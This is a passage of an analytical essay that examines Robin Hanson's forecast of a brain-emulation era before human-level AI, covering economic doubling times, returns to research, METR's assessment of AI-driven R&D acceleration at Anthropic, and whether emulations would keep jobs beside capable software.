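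Hanson also expected slower progress in computer hardware to hold AI back relative to other fields. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he had argued nearly the opposite, that once machines did most of the work, more people and money would go into computers, and computers would improve even faster. If he was right in 2008, an em economy would favour software and the gap would be shorter.

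### Other starting points

Hanson chose the halfway point as an illustration. Under his later median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, only 34 years of progress would remain if ems arrived in 2116, a century after his book. If ems arrived in the late 2040s, as Schons thinks possible, and human-level AI was due five years later, five years of progress would remain.

The table applies Hanson's method to these cases. The 7.5-year doubling time represents an em economy that grows only twice as fast as today's.

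| Years of progress left | Doublings | Clock time if the economy doubles monthly | Clock time if it doubles yearly | Clock time if it doubles every 7.5 years | Subjective time at a century per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 75 years | 1,000 years |
| 34 | 2.3 | 10 weeks | 2.3 years | 17 years | 230 years |
| 15 | 1 | 1 month | 1 year | 7.5 years | 100 years |
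| 5 | 0.33 | 10 days | 4 months | 2.5 years | 33 years |
| 0 (software comes first) | 0 | None | None | None | None |

The length of the gap can therefore be measured in doublings, clock time or subjective time, so estimates of ten days and 33 years could both describe the same future.

The years of progress left matter most, because they affect all three answers. A different growth rate changes the clock time but not the number of doublings, and a different em speed changes only the subjective time. Cutting the progress left from 150 years to five makes every answer 30 times smaller, and if software comes before ems, there is no gap. Unless progress falls below today's pace, the clock time can't exceed the years of progress left, even if ems don't speed up progress.

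### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson's main argument for monthly doubling comes from the history of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years, treating history as a series of eras, each with its own steady doubling time. In the model he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the transition to farming and 140-fold in the transition to industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks.

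He called this estimate "remarkably precise", but it depends on the choice of model. Another model in the same paper fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent for the first. Its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. Across the two models, ten doublings could take from three months to 40 years.

Hanson also checked how much each model would have predicted in 1900 that the world economy would grow in the twentieth century. His preferred model gives 22-fold growth and the other gives 35-fold, while the economy actually grew 37-fold. The world economy's doubling time is also far from the 6.3 years that his preferred model gives for the industrial era.

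His later version of the argument has an arithmetic problem. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that past jumps made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so an economy that doubles in 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so a week is too short, though a month is within the range, nearer the fast end.

He also argued from how quickly machines can copy themselves. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

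Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason, found none of this convincing. He wrote at Econlib (2016) that even if ems existed, a one-in-a-million chance of the economy doubling monthly would be "generous", and he predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree. His Econlib review of the book pointed to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, including zoning laws, regulation, natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly and slow humans had to do instead. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In another Econlib post, he said that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI.

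Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. He wrote that obstacles probably delayed both jumps but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to overcome the obstacles to ems might quickly dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that growth had twice sped up more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Caplan answered that faster growth brings more obstacles, and sooner, so overcoming a few isn't enough.

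Two historical jumps are too few to settle this. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tested the physical bottlenecks more directly in *The AI industrial explosion* (2026). He used official data on what each of 398 American industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. He then modelled how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all workers and all output went into further growth. After he allowed for poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays, he found that the economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years if its owners also consumed part of the output.

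Binder assumed full automation but otherwise kept today's technology, so better machines could make growth faster. By August he was confident enough to title a piece *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). A commenter on Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with him replied that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because his tables cover physical inputs such as ore and concrete but leave out other constraints such as zoning boards. The tables make Caplan's "never" hard to defend on physical grounds, but they also suggest that monthly doubling is about ten times too fast for today's factories.

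The em era would probably begin more slowly than this. When ems have just become cheaper than people, an em earns little more than the rent on its hardware. On Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, and brings in about $140,000 a year in rent, so it takes three years to earn back its price. If the owners spent all the rent on more servers, the number of servers would double in about two years. For the number to double every month, a server would have to earn back its price in about six weeks. Ems would therefore have to become far cheaper than human workers before their numbers could grow at Hanson's rate.

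### What survives if growth is slower

If software keeps pace with the economy, slower growth lengthens the gap in years without changing the number of doublings. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. At about that rate, Hanson's ten doublings would take 75 years, so the age of ems would last that long instead of a year or two. Caplan's objection therefore doesn't support the expectation that ordinary AI would arrive a few hours after the first ems.

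But the bottlenecks Caplan describes also make it less plausible that software would only keep pace with the economy, since a zoning board can block a factory but not an improvement to a program. Suppose bottlenecks held the economy to one doubling every 7.5 years while AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today. Software would then make the remaining 150 years of progress, measured at today's rate, in 15 years, during which the economy would double twice.

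Growth might also start slowly and speed up. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose an em economy followed the same path, with its growth rate doubling after every three doublings. Its first three doublings would take a year each, the next three half a year each, the next three a quarter of a year each, and the tenth about six weeks, for a total of 5.4 years. Software would catch up before the economy reached monthly doubling. With only five years of progress left, the wait would be about four months instead of ten days.

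The figure of a thousand subjective years is less certain, because it requires very fast ems. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder estimates that early ems would run at roughly human speed, and at most about five times faster. At five times human speed, the chips would have only 20 millionths of a second between exchanges of signals, and the calculations for the neurons alone would take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, the interval would be too short even for those calculations.

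At five times human speed, Hanson's ten months would feel like about four years to an em, barely long enough to finish a university degree. The 5.4-year path would feel like 27 years, or most of a career. Hanson expects ems to run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling, so that their early training stays useful. Employers would want that speed, but they would get it only if engineers could build much faster hardware.

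The subjective length of the gap also depends on how fast an em runs. An em that runs at half speed needs about half as much computing but the same memory, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest ems would run at about a ten-billionth of human speed. To them, the ten months would feel like less than three thousandths of a second.

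## Asking whether emulated researchers would close the gap quickly

Hanson's ten doublings depend on software improving no faster than the economy grows. Ems could make software improve faster than that by going into AI research. They might think much faster than people, and a company with one brilliant em researcher could make a million copies. Many readers who expected ordinary AI within hours of the first ems had something like this in mind.

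### Three centuries in a tenth of a second

Hanson states the boldest version of the objection in a post on Overcoming Bias. Once emulations are cheap, someone could run a million top AI researchers, each worth a hundred average ones and running a million times faster than a person. The world has so far had only about a thousand average AI researchers at a time, so the new workforce would do research 100 billion times as fast (1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000). It would make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second, and the reward for getting there first would persuade somebody to pay for it.

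Hanson thinks the factor of a hundred for quality is much too high. Some researchers publish far more than others, but this is partly luck and partly because they entered the right field at the right time. Young copies of the same people working in other fields would probably not repeat that success. He accepts that people differ more in pure mathematics, but thinks it contributes little to innovation.

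He is probably right, but it hardly matters here, because without the factor of a hundred the tenth of a second becomes only ten seconds. Ems would also make it easier to find good researchers, since an employer could try out copies of a thousand people on the actual problem and keep only the best.

Hanson also argues that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that progress in one field helps others. If formal research were as powerful as the objection implies, countries that spend more on it should grow much faster, and he sees little sign of that. This comparison is weak evidence, because a country that does no research can still use other countries' ideas and buy the machines their researchers invented.

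AI research provides better evidence for Hanson's point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on different combinations of each year's published methods and public text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better text cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. People outside AI research wrote most of that text, and a million ems could not have made them write it sooner. But ems could have collected and filtered the text, and written new text themselves, so the result only partly supports Hanson's point.

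### The square root

Hanson's most quantitative reply is that extra researchers add less and less. Doubling the number of researchers will probably double the number of papers but not the amount of useful progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same good ideas. He says that where people have measured the relationship, the rate of progress looks closer to the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would make progress twice as fast.

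The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000. Dividing three centuries, or about 2.6 million hours, by 316,000 gives a little over eight hours. So even if Hanson is right about the square root, it only lengthens the estimate from a tenth of a second to that long, and his critics had already said "a few hours".

The square root may even understate how much fast ems would speed up research. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, but a researcher who thinks twice as fast does not have to duplicate anything. If the square root applies only to the number and quality of the ems, and their speed counts in full, research goes 316 × 1,000,000 times as fast, and three centuries of research take 30 seconds.

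Their computers would not speed up with them, though. To an em running a million times faster than a person, an experiment that takes an hour of clock time would seem to last 114 years. AI researchers run a lot of experiments, so most of that speed would be wasted.

A different kind of diminishing return could help Hanson much more. The eight-hour figure is based on the assumption that research effort stayed constant over three centuries of progress, but ideas usually get harder to find. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that the decline comes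 from the problems rather than the people working on them, so new kinds of researcher would face it too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard formula that includes both effects:

rate of progress = *α* × *S*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology they have reached, and *α* is a constant. A *λ* below 1 means researchers get in each other's way, and 0.5 gives Hanson's square root. A positive *β* means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

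With a positive *β*, steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. If the number grows at a rate *g*, then 300 years of steady progress takes as much work as the original workforce would do in (e^(300*λg*) − 1) ÷ *λg* years. The table shows how long the objection's enormous workforce would need, with *λ* at 0.5:

| Growth in research effort behind the past pace | Years of work at the original effort | Time for the em workforce |
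|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 8 hours |
| 4 percent a year | 20,000 | 23 days |
| 10 percent a year | 65 million | 207 years |

Research effort across the whole economy grew by about 4 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for an ordinary field. AI research has recently grown much faster, but Hanson can't rely on the bottom row. Growth of 10 percent a year for three centuries would turn a thousand researchers into ten million billion. People couldn't keep up the past rate of progress either, then, and his estimate of "centuries" would be far too short.

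### What the workforce would cost

The case that emulated researchers would not close the gap quickly depends mainly on Hanson's reply about cost. Because an em's cost rises with its speed, a million ems at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed. A trillion is nearly 300 times the number of people who work today. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on one project, and Hanson points out that a whole em era could pass first.

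Suppose each human-speed em costs $40 an hour, about the price at which ems start to compete with people. A trillion ems would cost $40 trillion an hour, which would use up a year of the world's present output in under three hours. If extra researchers did not get in each other's way, the project would take only a tenth of a second, and the rent would be about $1 billion. But someone would first have to build enough computers to run a trillion ems, and no one would do that for a tenth of a second of use.

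This rules out the figure of a trillion, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The next table shows how long it would take to cover the 150 years of progress that remain in Hanson's example. It assumes square-root returns and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Em researchers at human speed | Compared with today's world workforce | Time if each equals an average researcher | Time if each equals a hundred |
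|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03 percent | 4.7 years | 5.7 months |
| 100 million | 3 percent | 5.7 months | 17 days |
| 1 trillion | Nearly 300 times | 42 hours | 4 hours |

Hanson's estimate was ten months. A hundred million ordinary em researchers would take less time, and would cost about $8 trillion a year if each cost as much as a full-time worker on $40 an hour. That is around 7 percent of world output, which is a lot for one project but conceivable if the payoff is the largest in history, and the price would fall as ems got cheaper. Cost therefore rules out "a few hours" at the start of the em era, but not a few months.

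These times depend on the objection's figure of a thousand researchers, which is rough. Grace and colleagues alone surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. If the past rate of progress had taken 100,000 researchers, every time in the table would be ten times longer, and a hundred million average ems would need 4.7 years to close the gap. Ordinary growth in Hanson's em economy would have closed it before then.

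### If every field speeds up

Hanson could also defend his ten doublings even if research goes much faster, because ems could speed up other fields as much as AI research. Software might then still only keep pace with the economy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for progress in technology as a whole that accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Under this formula, if AI research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade, technology would advance by more than 300 years' worth at the normal pace. That would cover the whole gap in Hanson's example, but in ten years instead of eight hours, and it would transform farming and medicine along with software.

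The reply works less well for fields that have to wait for physical processes. If researchers think a thousand times faster but used to spend a fifth of their time waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, their work goes only about five times faster. If they spent only a hundredth of their time waiting, it goes 91 times faster. Hanson says such fields can spend more to compensate. For example, a drug company could run a hundred trials at once, but it couldn't finish a five-year trial in a week.

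He concludes that software would gain only a modest advantage if only a modest fraction of fields faced strong physical limits. That fraction is probably large, because much of the economy consists of growing, building, moving and healing things. But AI researchers also have to wait for computers to train new models. If they spend half their time waiting, thinking a thousand times faster will at most double their progress. Software's advantage over other fields therefore depends on how much computing power the ems can get.

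Emulated researchers could probably get plenty of computing, because it must become about a thousand times cheaper before ems can compete with human workers. By then AI developers could run a thousand times as many experiments for the same money, whether the researchers were people or ems. Much of the progress in hardware has to happen before the em era can begin, although Hanson expected slower hardware progress to hold software back.

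### Learning from the brains themselves

Researchers could also advance AI by studying ems, though Nick Bostrom expects this kind of help to arrive before ems do. He writes in The Conversation that a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind would probably come before an accurate copy of a person. He thinks the research would probably contribute to brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI before it produced even the crude emulation.

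Bostrom's reason is that an AI developer may need to learn much less from the brain than an emulator does. Scientists already know that the brain is a network, that it learns partly from reward and that it processes perceptions in layers. There may be only a few more basic principles to find. Someone who found them could build a system that used them and ignore the messy biological details, which emulators would still have to get right. If he is right, conventional AI arrives first and the gap that Hanson describes never opens.

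A programmer with more than twenty years' experience made a similar point in a comment on Overcoming Bias. He compared asking how ems would write software to asking how much hay a horseless carriage needs. He thought the problems people solved while working toward an em would lead to better programming tools that were nothing like ems.

Hanson disagrees because he thinks a brain is very hard to learn from. In an email discussion in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine having dozens of tangled old finance programs that do similar jobs. The readers have only the object code, which the machine runs, and not the source code, which programmers wrote. Working out how to write a clean, general finance system from these programs would be very hard. He thinks the brain is that kind of object code, and nobody ever wrote source code for it.

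Rafal Smigrodzki, on the same mailing list, replied that a brain organises itself by applying a fairly small number of principles to what it experiences, whereas programmers spelled out every step of old finance programs. The brain also has separable parts. People have moved a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the spinal cord and large parts of the brain. Researchers with an em could look at the state of every cell, so they should learn far more.

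Hanson answered that plenty of ordinary software learns from data, and its object code is just as hard to read. He argued that one experiment with a limb doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software, and that nobody knows whether the brain relies on only a few principles. He said the idea that brains would be vastly easier to understand "sounds like wishful thinking".

Language models give some support to both views. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, yet nobody can fully explain how a large model does what it does. So, as Hanson says, complete access doesn't bring understanding. But the program that trains a language model is short compared with what the model learns, and developers routinely improve models without understanding their contents. For that, a better training method matters much more than being able to read what an old model has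 learned.

That favours Smigrodzki on the point that matters for how long the gap would last. An em can't hold a job for long unless its makers have got the brain's learning rules right, and those rules are what an AI developer would most want to borrow. The makers might have the rules only as thousands of separate facts about cells, without knowing which matter. But they could switch off the features those facts describe, one at a time, in a working em and see whether it still learned.

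### Emulated programmers at work

In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson asks software engineers how ems would do their jobs and lists some starting assumptions. An em who has just finished a program could save a copy of herself. Ten years later, when nobody remembers why the program works as it does, the firm could wake the copy and ask her about it, or have her change it.

An em could also sketch a design and then split into temporary copies that each write one part. The copies would start with the same understanding of the whole, so they should misunderstand one another less than members of a human team do. They would still have to agree on how the parts fit together, and with twenty copies, any of 190 pairs might need to talk. Hanson doesn't assume that anyone could merge the copies afterwards to combine what they had learned.

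An em programmer running at Hanson's usual thousand times human speed would wait what felt like nearly three hours for a program that takes ten seconds to run. The wait would feel longer in a race to finish a product, when ems would run faster. François-René Rideau, a programmer whom Hanson quotes, thinks such ems would go back to habits from the days of punched cards, when a mistake could waste a day. They would write short, abstract programs and have computers check everything possible in advance. If a message took a tenth of a second to cross the world and back, the reply would seem to take 100 seconds, and Rideau expects that agreeing on a small change to shared code would become as laborious as agreeing on an international standard is now.

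AI research has much longer waits than that. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, that would be 250 to 330 years. She could pause or run slowly until the results came in, but then her speed would gain her very little. Many copies at roughly human speed would probably be more useful for this work than a few very fast ones, and the square root applies to them in full.

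### Measured returns to research

Economists have tried to measure the *returns to research* in software more exactly than Hanson's square root does. The usual measure is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithms' efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

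Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86 a year (both in natural logarithms, so staff grew about 2.4-fold each year). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

The value of *r* matters most when AI does the research itself. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. When their efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many of them. After one doubling of total research there are 2^*r* times as many researchers, but the next doubling takes twice as much work, so it lasts 2^(1 − *r*) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slows if *r* is below 1.

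Tadepalli also lists estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues. The last column shows the formula's result for each central estimate.

| Estimate | Field | *r* | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.4 days |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 2.4 months |
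| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 3.4 months |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 7.8 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 2.9 years |

The estimates are all fairly close to 1, so a small error changes the answer from a slowdown to an explosion. The efficiency figures used in them differ by a factor of ten between sources.

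Some of the measured gain in software efficiency may also come from bigger computers. Davidson imagines a new method that saves 10 percent of the computing in a small training run but makes a huge run four times as efficient. If a company discovers the method and then builds much bigger computers, the gain will look like a fourfold improvement in software. With a fixed stock of computers, the company would have saved only 10 percent. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computers have grown much.

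Tadepalli adds a condition that other models leave out. As well as getting cheaper to run, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizons that AI is becoming able to do new tasks more than fast enough to meet this condition. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. His model omits the computing needed for experiments, which might slow progress even if both conditions held.

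Ems would meet this model's condition about tasks on their first day, because they could do every research task that people can. But improving conventional AI would not give them more ems, which would require a better emulation program or more computers. Without that feedback, a large em workforce would give AI research a single large boost, and ideas would then get harder to find as usual. The feedback could start only when conventional AI was good enough to do much of the research, and by then ems might not be needed for that work.

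### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies are already running a small version of this experiment by using copies of their own models as researchers. The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on computing, staffing, AI use and test scores, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

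METR concluded that, on tasks with well-specified goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many tests, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This multiple falls to 1.4 when the index includes other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would make the speed-up look too large, or its models are less finely tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

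METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it soon might.

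Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. He argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computers for experiments, separate from those that train the final model. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubled research labour and the company also doubled its computing, progress would double, but the extra labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. After accounting for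 the added computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The exponent of 0.55 is close to Hanson's square root, though it comes from a different argument. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculated, the formula implies that AI multiplied research labour by about 2.6, which is less than one and a half doublings. The objection's hundred-billion-fold increase is more than 36 doublings, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about its effect.

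The result matters more for Hanson's estimate that ems would speed up software by less than a factor of two compared with other fields. Anthropic has roughly reached that factor without ems. But the pace of progress can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress on its index of AI ability nearly doubled in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research and around when models trained to reason step by step appeared.

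METR's other analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), uses data on 13 OpenAI models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who published them because he wants AI companies to agree on shared safety limits based partly on this measure. All 13 models were tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

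A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw, offers an ordinary explanation for the sevenfold fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a lot of unused computing power all at once. If so, the fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should level off when the backlog runs out.

Loss also measures only one part of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss broke from its old trend, but broader indexes of ability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in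 how well they use a long stretch of their own output, which loss doesn't capture. This is only a hypothesis, but for now the index scores are a better guide than loss to how much faster AI is learning to do useful work.

### Copied AIs and copied people

The objection is attractive because a company can copy em researchers as often as its computers allow, save one's state at a useful moment, and have thousands work on a problem together. It can do the same with AI researchers. Both kinds have to wait for experiments, and neither can make ideas easier to find.

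An em of a top researcher could contribute more than a copy of a current AI. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of a mediocre AI may be like those students, but a company could run a million ems of Radford, each with his ability. Results from current AI may therefore understate what ems could do, since METR found that AI still can't do the most important work alone.

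In other ways it overstates what emulated researchers could do. AI researchers improve with each new model, but an em stays about as good as the person it copied. AI researchers also need far fewer chips. If one copy of an AI model needs eight chips, the 20,000 chips needed for a single em could run 2,500 AI researchers. A laboratory would give the chips to the em only if she could do something that all 2,500 of them could not.

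## Asking whether emulations would keep jobs beside capable software

Hanson's ten doublings end when software can do what ems do. He later came to think that ems might keep many of their jobs after that, or lose them one at a time over a long period. He argued this in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an Overcoming Bias post dated 9 July 2019 in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts.

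### Gravel, asphalt and walking

Some new technologies nearly eliminate the old ones. Asphalt roads carry almost all traffic, though a lot of road is still gravel. Other old technologies last. People still walk despite having cars and trains, and they still build with wood and buy paper books.

Hanson's explanation compares a new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. A car is far better than walking for a 50-mile journey but useless for crossing a room. If the advantage roughly follows a bell curve and its average equals one standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies), the old technology is still better in about 16 percent of uses. At two standard deviations it is better in about 2 percent, and at three in about 0.1 percent.

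Mental work is extremely varied, and so are the people and programs that do it. Hanson therefore expected brains to keep doing some of it long after computers were earning most of the pay. Machines have been replacing manual labour for centuries, yet people still do many important tasks by hand, and no single general machine has replaced all the others.

### The same chips

Chips keep improving and brains don't, which helps software by about the same amount in every job. Software's average advantage over human workers therefore grows while the variation across jobs stays the same, so software could eventually outcompete them in nearly every job.

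Ems and software would both run on chips, so better chips would help both equally. Hanson even expected ems to take back jobs that people had lost to software. If software does a job for $25 an hour after replacing a person who was paid $40, an em that costs $10 an hour would take the job back, and the share of pay going to software would fall.

Ems and software would run on chips that cost the same, but an em could need many more of them. An em that needs 20,000 chips costs 2,500 times as much to run as an AI model that needs eight. Halving the price of chips halves both costs, so the ratio stays the same. Hanson is right that better chips would no longer widen software's lead over brains, but software would keep the lead it already had.

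### Why brains might be better at some work

Ems would have to be much better than software at something to overcome a cost disadvantage like that. Hanson explains why they might be in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an Overcoming Bias post that Panickssery's collection dates to 21 January 2019.

A programmer with a new problem can write new code from scratch. Programmers try to keep each piece of code modular, with few connections to the rest, so that changing one piece doesn't force changes elsewhere. Working this way is quick, but it leaves the whole system poorly organised.

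Evolution could not write new brain software from scratch. Brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware. A new ability therefore required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way to store what was already there. Hanson thinks this long search for compactness made brains very well integrated, so they are hard to take apart but can handle an enormous range of problems.

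He expects software to do narrow tasks that change quickly, and ems to do stable jobs in which every decision affects many others. In his words, "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". He also expects ems' jobs to cluster, because ems would find it easier to coordinate with other ems. Once ems held a group of connected jobs, software would have trouble taking over just one of them.

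Hanson also blames modularity for the decay of old software, which he calls "rot". The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered counterexamples. Linux began as a way to run Unix on one kind of PC, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet. Apache, a widely used web server, has a name that puns on "a patched server". Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, that such systems last because their core design suits a stable problem, so programmers can keep adding to it without changing it. That answer is reasonable, but it undermines his forecast for ems, because he expects brains to have the advantage on stable problems and Linux shows that software can last there too.

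### Are language models like brains?

Large language models fit Hanson's description of brains better than his description of software. Training develops a model's skills together, without programmers writing each one separately, by adjusting billions of numbers, many of which contribute to both translation and programming. The model's size is also limited. One with 70 billion adjustable numbers might train on more than a trillion short pieces of text, far too many to memorise, so training favours compact patterns that cover many cases. Hanson argues that the same kind of pressure made brains well organised.

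A reader at Overcoming Bias made the related objection that neural networks, including the human brain, have little fixed design compared with hand-written programs. People get better for decades as they take on one task after another, and the reader attributed their eventual decline to ageing cells rather than an overloaded design.

Models decay in one sense, because training an old model on new material can damage its existing skills. But developers can replace the model using the same training program and much of the same data, so starting again mainly takes computing power. Software rot would therefore protect ems' jobs much less than it would if people had to rewrite everything by hand.

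Hanson also proposed a test of his theory: code that software writes should be even more modular than code that people write, and should rot faster. A programmer in the comments agreed, saying that when a database changes, programmers regenerate the code that a tool built from it and hardly ever edit that code by hand. But such tools mostly fill in templates, so the code that language models write would be a much better test.

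Ems could still have the advantage of learning on the job. Hanson notes that artificial systems separate learning from doing, while brains don't. Most language models stop learning after training and rely on notes when they work. An em would improve at her job by doing it, if her makers had got the learning rules right. That would help most in the complicated, long-lasting jobs that Hanson expects ems to keep.

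### Two jobs at two prices

Suppose an em costs $20 an hour to run. Software can do an hour of her bookkeeping in half an hour. Running a hospital department is much harder for it. To match one hour of the em's work there, the software has to run for 40 hours, trying out plans and checking them. The table shows what each hour of the em's work would cost if software did it instead:

| Job | Em | Software at $2 an hour | Software at 20 cents an hour |
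|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $20 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Running a hospital department | $20 | $80 | $8 |

Ems keep a job only if the number of software hours needed to replace one em hour is greater than the em's hourly price divided by the software's. Suppose ems cost $20 an hour. When software costs $2 an hour, the ratio is 10, and ems lose bookkeeping jobs but keep the job of running a hospital. When software costs 20 cents an hour, the ratio is 100, and ems lose both, even though the software is no better at running a hospital than before.

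At a ratio of 2,500, an hour of the hospital work would cost 32 cents. The ratio would be lower if an em could work with fewer synapses, or if difficult work needed software that filled thousands of chips. It would be higher if one copy of a model served many customers at once, as copies usually do today.

The bell curve gives a rough idea of how much work ems would keep at that ratio. Suppose software and ems work equally fast at the typical job, and one standard deviation in their relative speed is a factor of ten. Ems would then be cheaper for about 0.03 percent of jobs. If the standard deviation were a factor of a hundred, they would be cheaper for 4 to 5 percent. They would also keep any job that software couldn't do at all.

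Comparative advantage can keep people in work beside better machines, but it wouldn't protect emulations, because the owner of the chips an emulation runs on could use those chips to run software instead.

Employers might try to make ems cheaper by removing parts of the brain that a job didn't need. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, one reader thought employers could remove love, hate and other desires and reward ems directly for finishing work. Another replied that whatever lets people love a spouse probably also attaches them to their colleagues and their firm. If brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks, the second reader is probably right. The integration that is supposed to make ems valuable would then also keep them expensive, because an employer would have to pay for nearly a whole brain even for bookkeeping.

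### A sudden advance or several broad systems

Many of Hanson's opponents expect a general AI system to do nearly all mental work, whether or not brain emulations exist. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, an essay replying to him, describes brain emulation as very unlikely and predicts that, even if it happened, artificial intelligence would become overwhelmingly important "as soon as the emulations invent it".

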